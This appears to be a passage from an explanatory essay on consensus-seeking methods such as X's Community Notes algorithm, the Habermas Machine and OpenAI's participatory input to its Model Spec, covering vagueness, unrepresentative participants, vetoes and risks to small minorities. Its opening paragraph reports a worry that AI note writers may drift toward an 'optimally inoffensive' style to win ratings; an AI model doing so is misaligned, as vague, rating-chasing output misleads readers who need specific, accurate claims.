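A statement can win broad support by being vague. Critics make the same complaint about the Borda count. Li and colleagues fear that AI writers will settle on an "optimally inoffensive" style of note, so they propose rewarding AI systems for trying new approaches as well as for good ratings, and keeping human writers in the system. The danger seems greatest for general principles. People can all support "balanced information" and still disagree about whether a conspiracy theory deserves balance. This is one of the subjects on which OpenAI's participants differed from the Model Spec. Notes on a post leave less room for vagueness because they have to address a specific claim, and OpenAI's criteria for single questions are also fairly concrete.

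Participants are seldom typical of the people affected. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and the company accepts that this requirement and its choice of questions shaped the results. Contributors to Community Notes are volunteers who, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), need a verified phone number and at least six months on X. Indicator reported that only 29% of those who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. This turnover makes it harder to keep the agreement current.

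The designers respond that their algorithm gives weight to both camps, whatever their size. This corrects for a lopsided pool of raters, but it does not mean that everyone finds the notes equally helpful. In the second survey by Wojcik and colleagues, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with almost half of Republicans.

Requiring support from both camps also lets either one block a true note. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. This is reasonable for X, where a post without a note stays as it was. It suits chatbots less well, because a user who asks for the maximum dose of a drug needs the correct figure, whether or not both camps accept it.

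Small minorities have less protection than large ones. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X measures viewpoints on a single scale, so its algorithm detects only disagreement along that scale. Suppose 5% of raters in each camp belong to the same religious minority, and all of them find a note insulting. Their objections lower support by at most five percentage points in each camp, so X will probably still show the note. Garson raised a similar concern about the Habermas Machine, that a group too small to influence a statement might be the group the statement affects most. Tessler and colleagues replied in part that, in their data, successful statements incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

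In some places, the risk to minorities may be a reason not to use such a system. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, advises particular caution about countries with repressive governments and those in crisis or conflict. Developers who rely on broad agreement can at least publish what it left out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that their shorter list often reflects the dominant views among participants, and released the full set of conflicting criteria alongside it. Other people can then check whose views the final version dropped, as they can with methods that keep each annotator's label.
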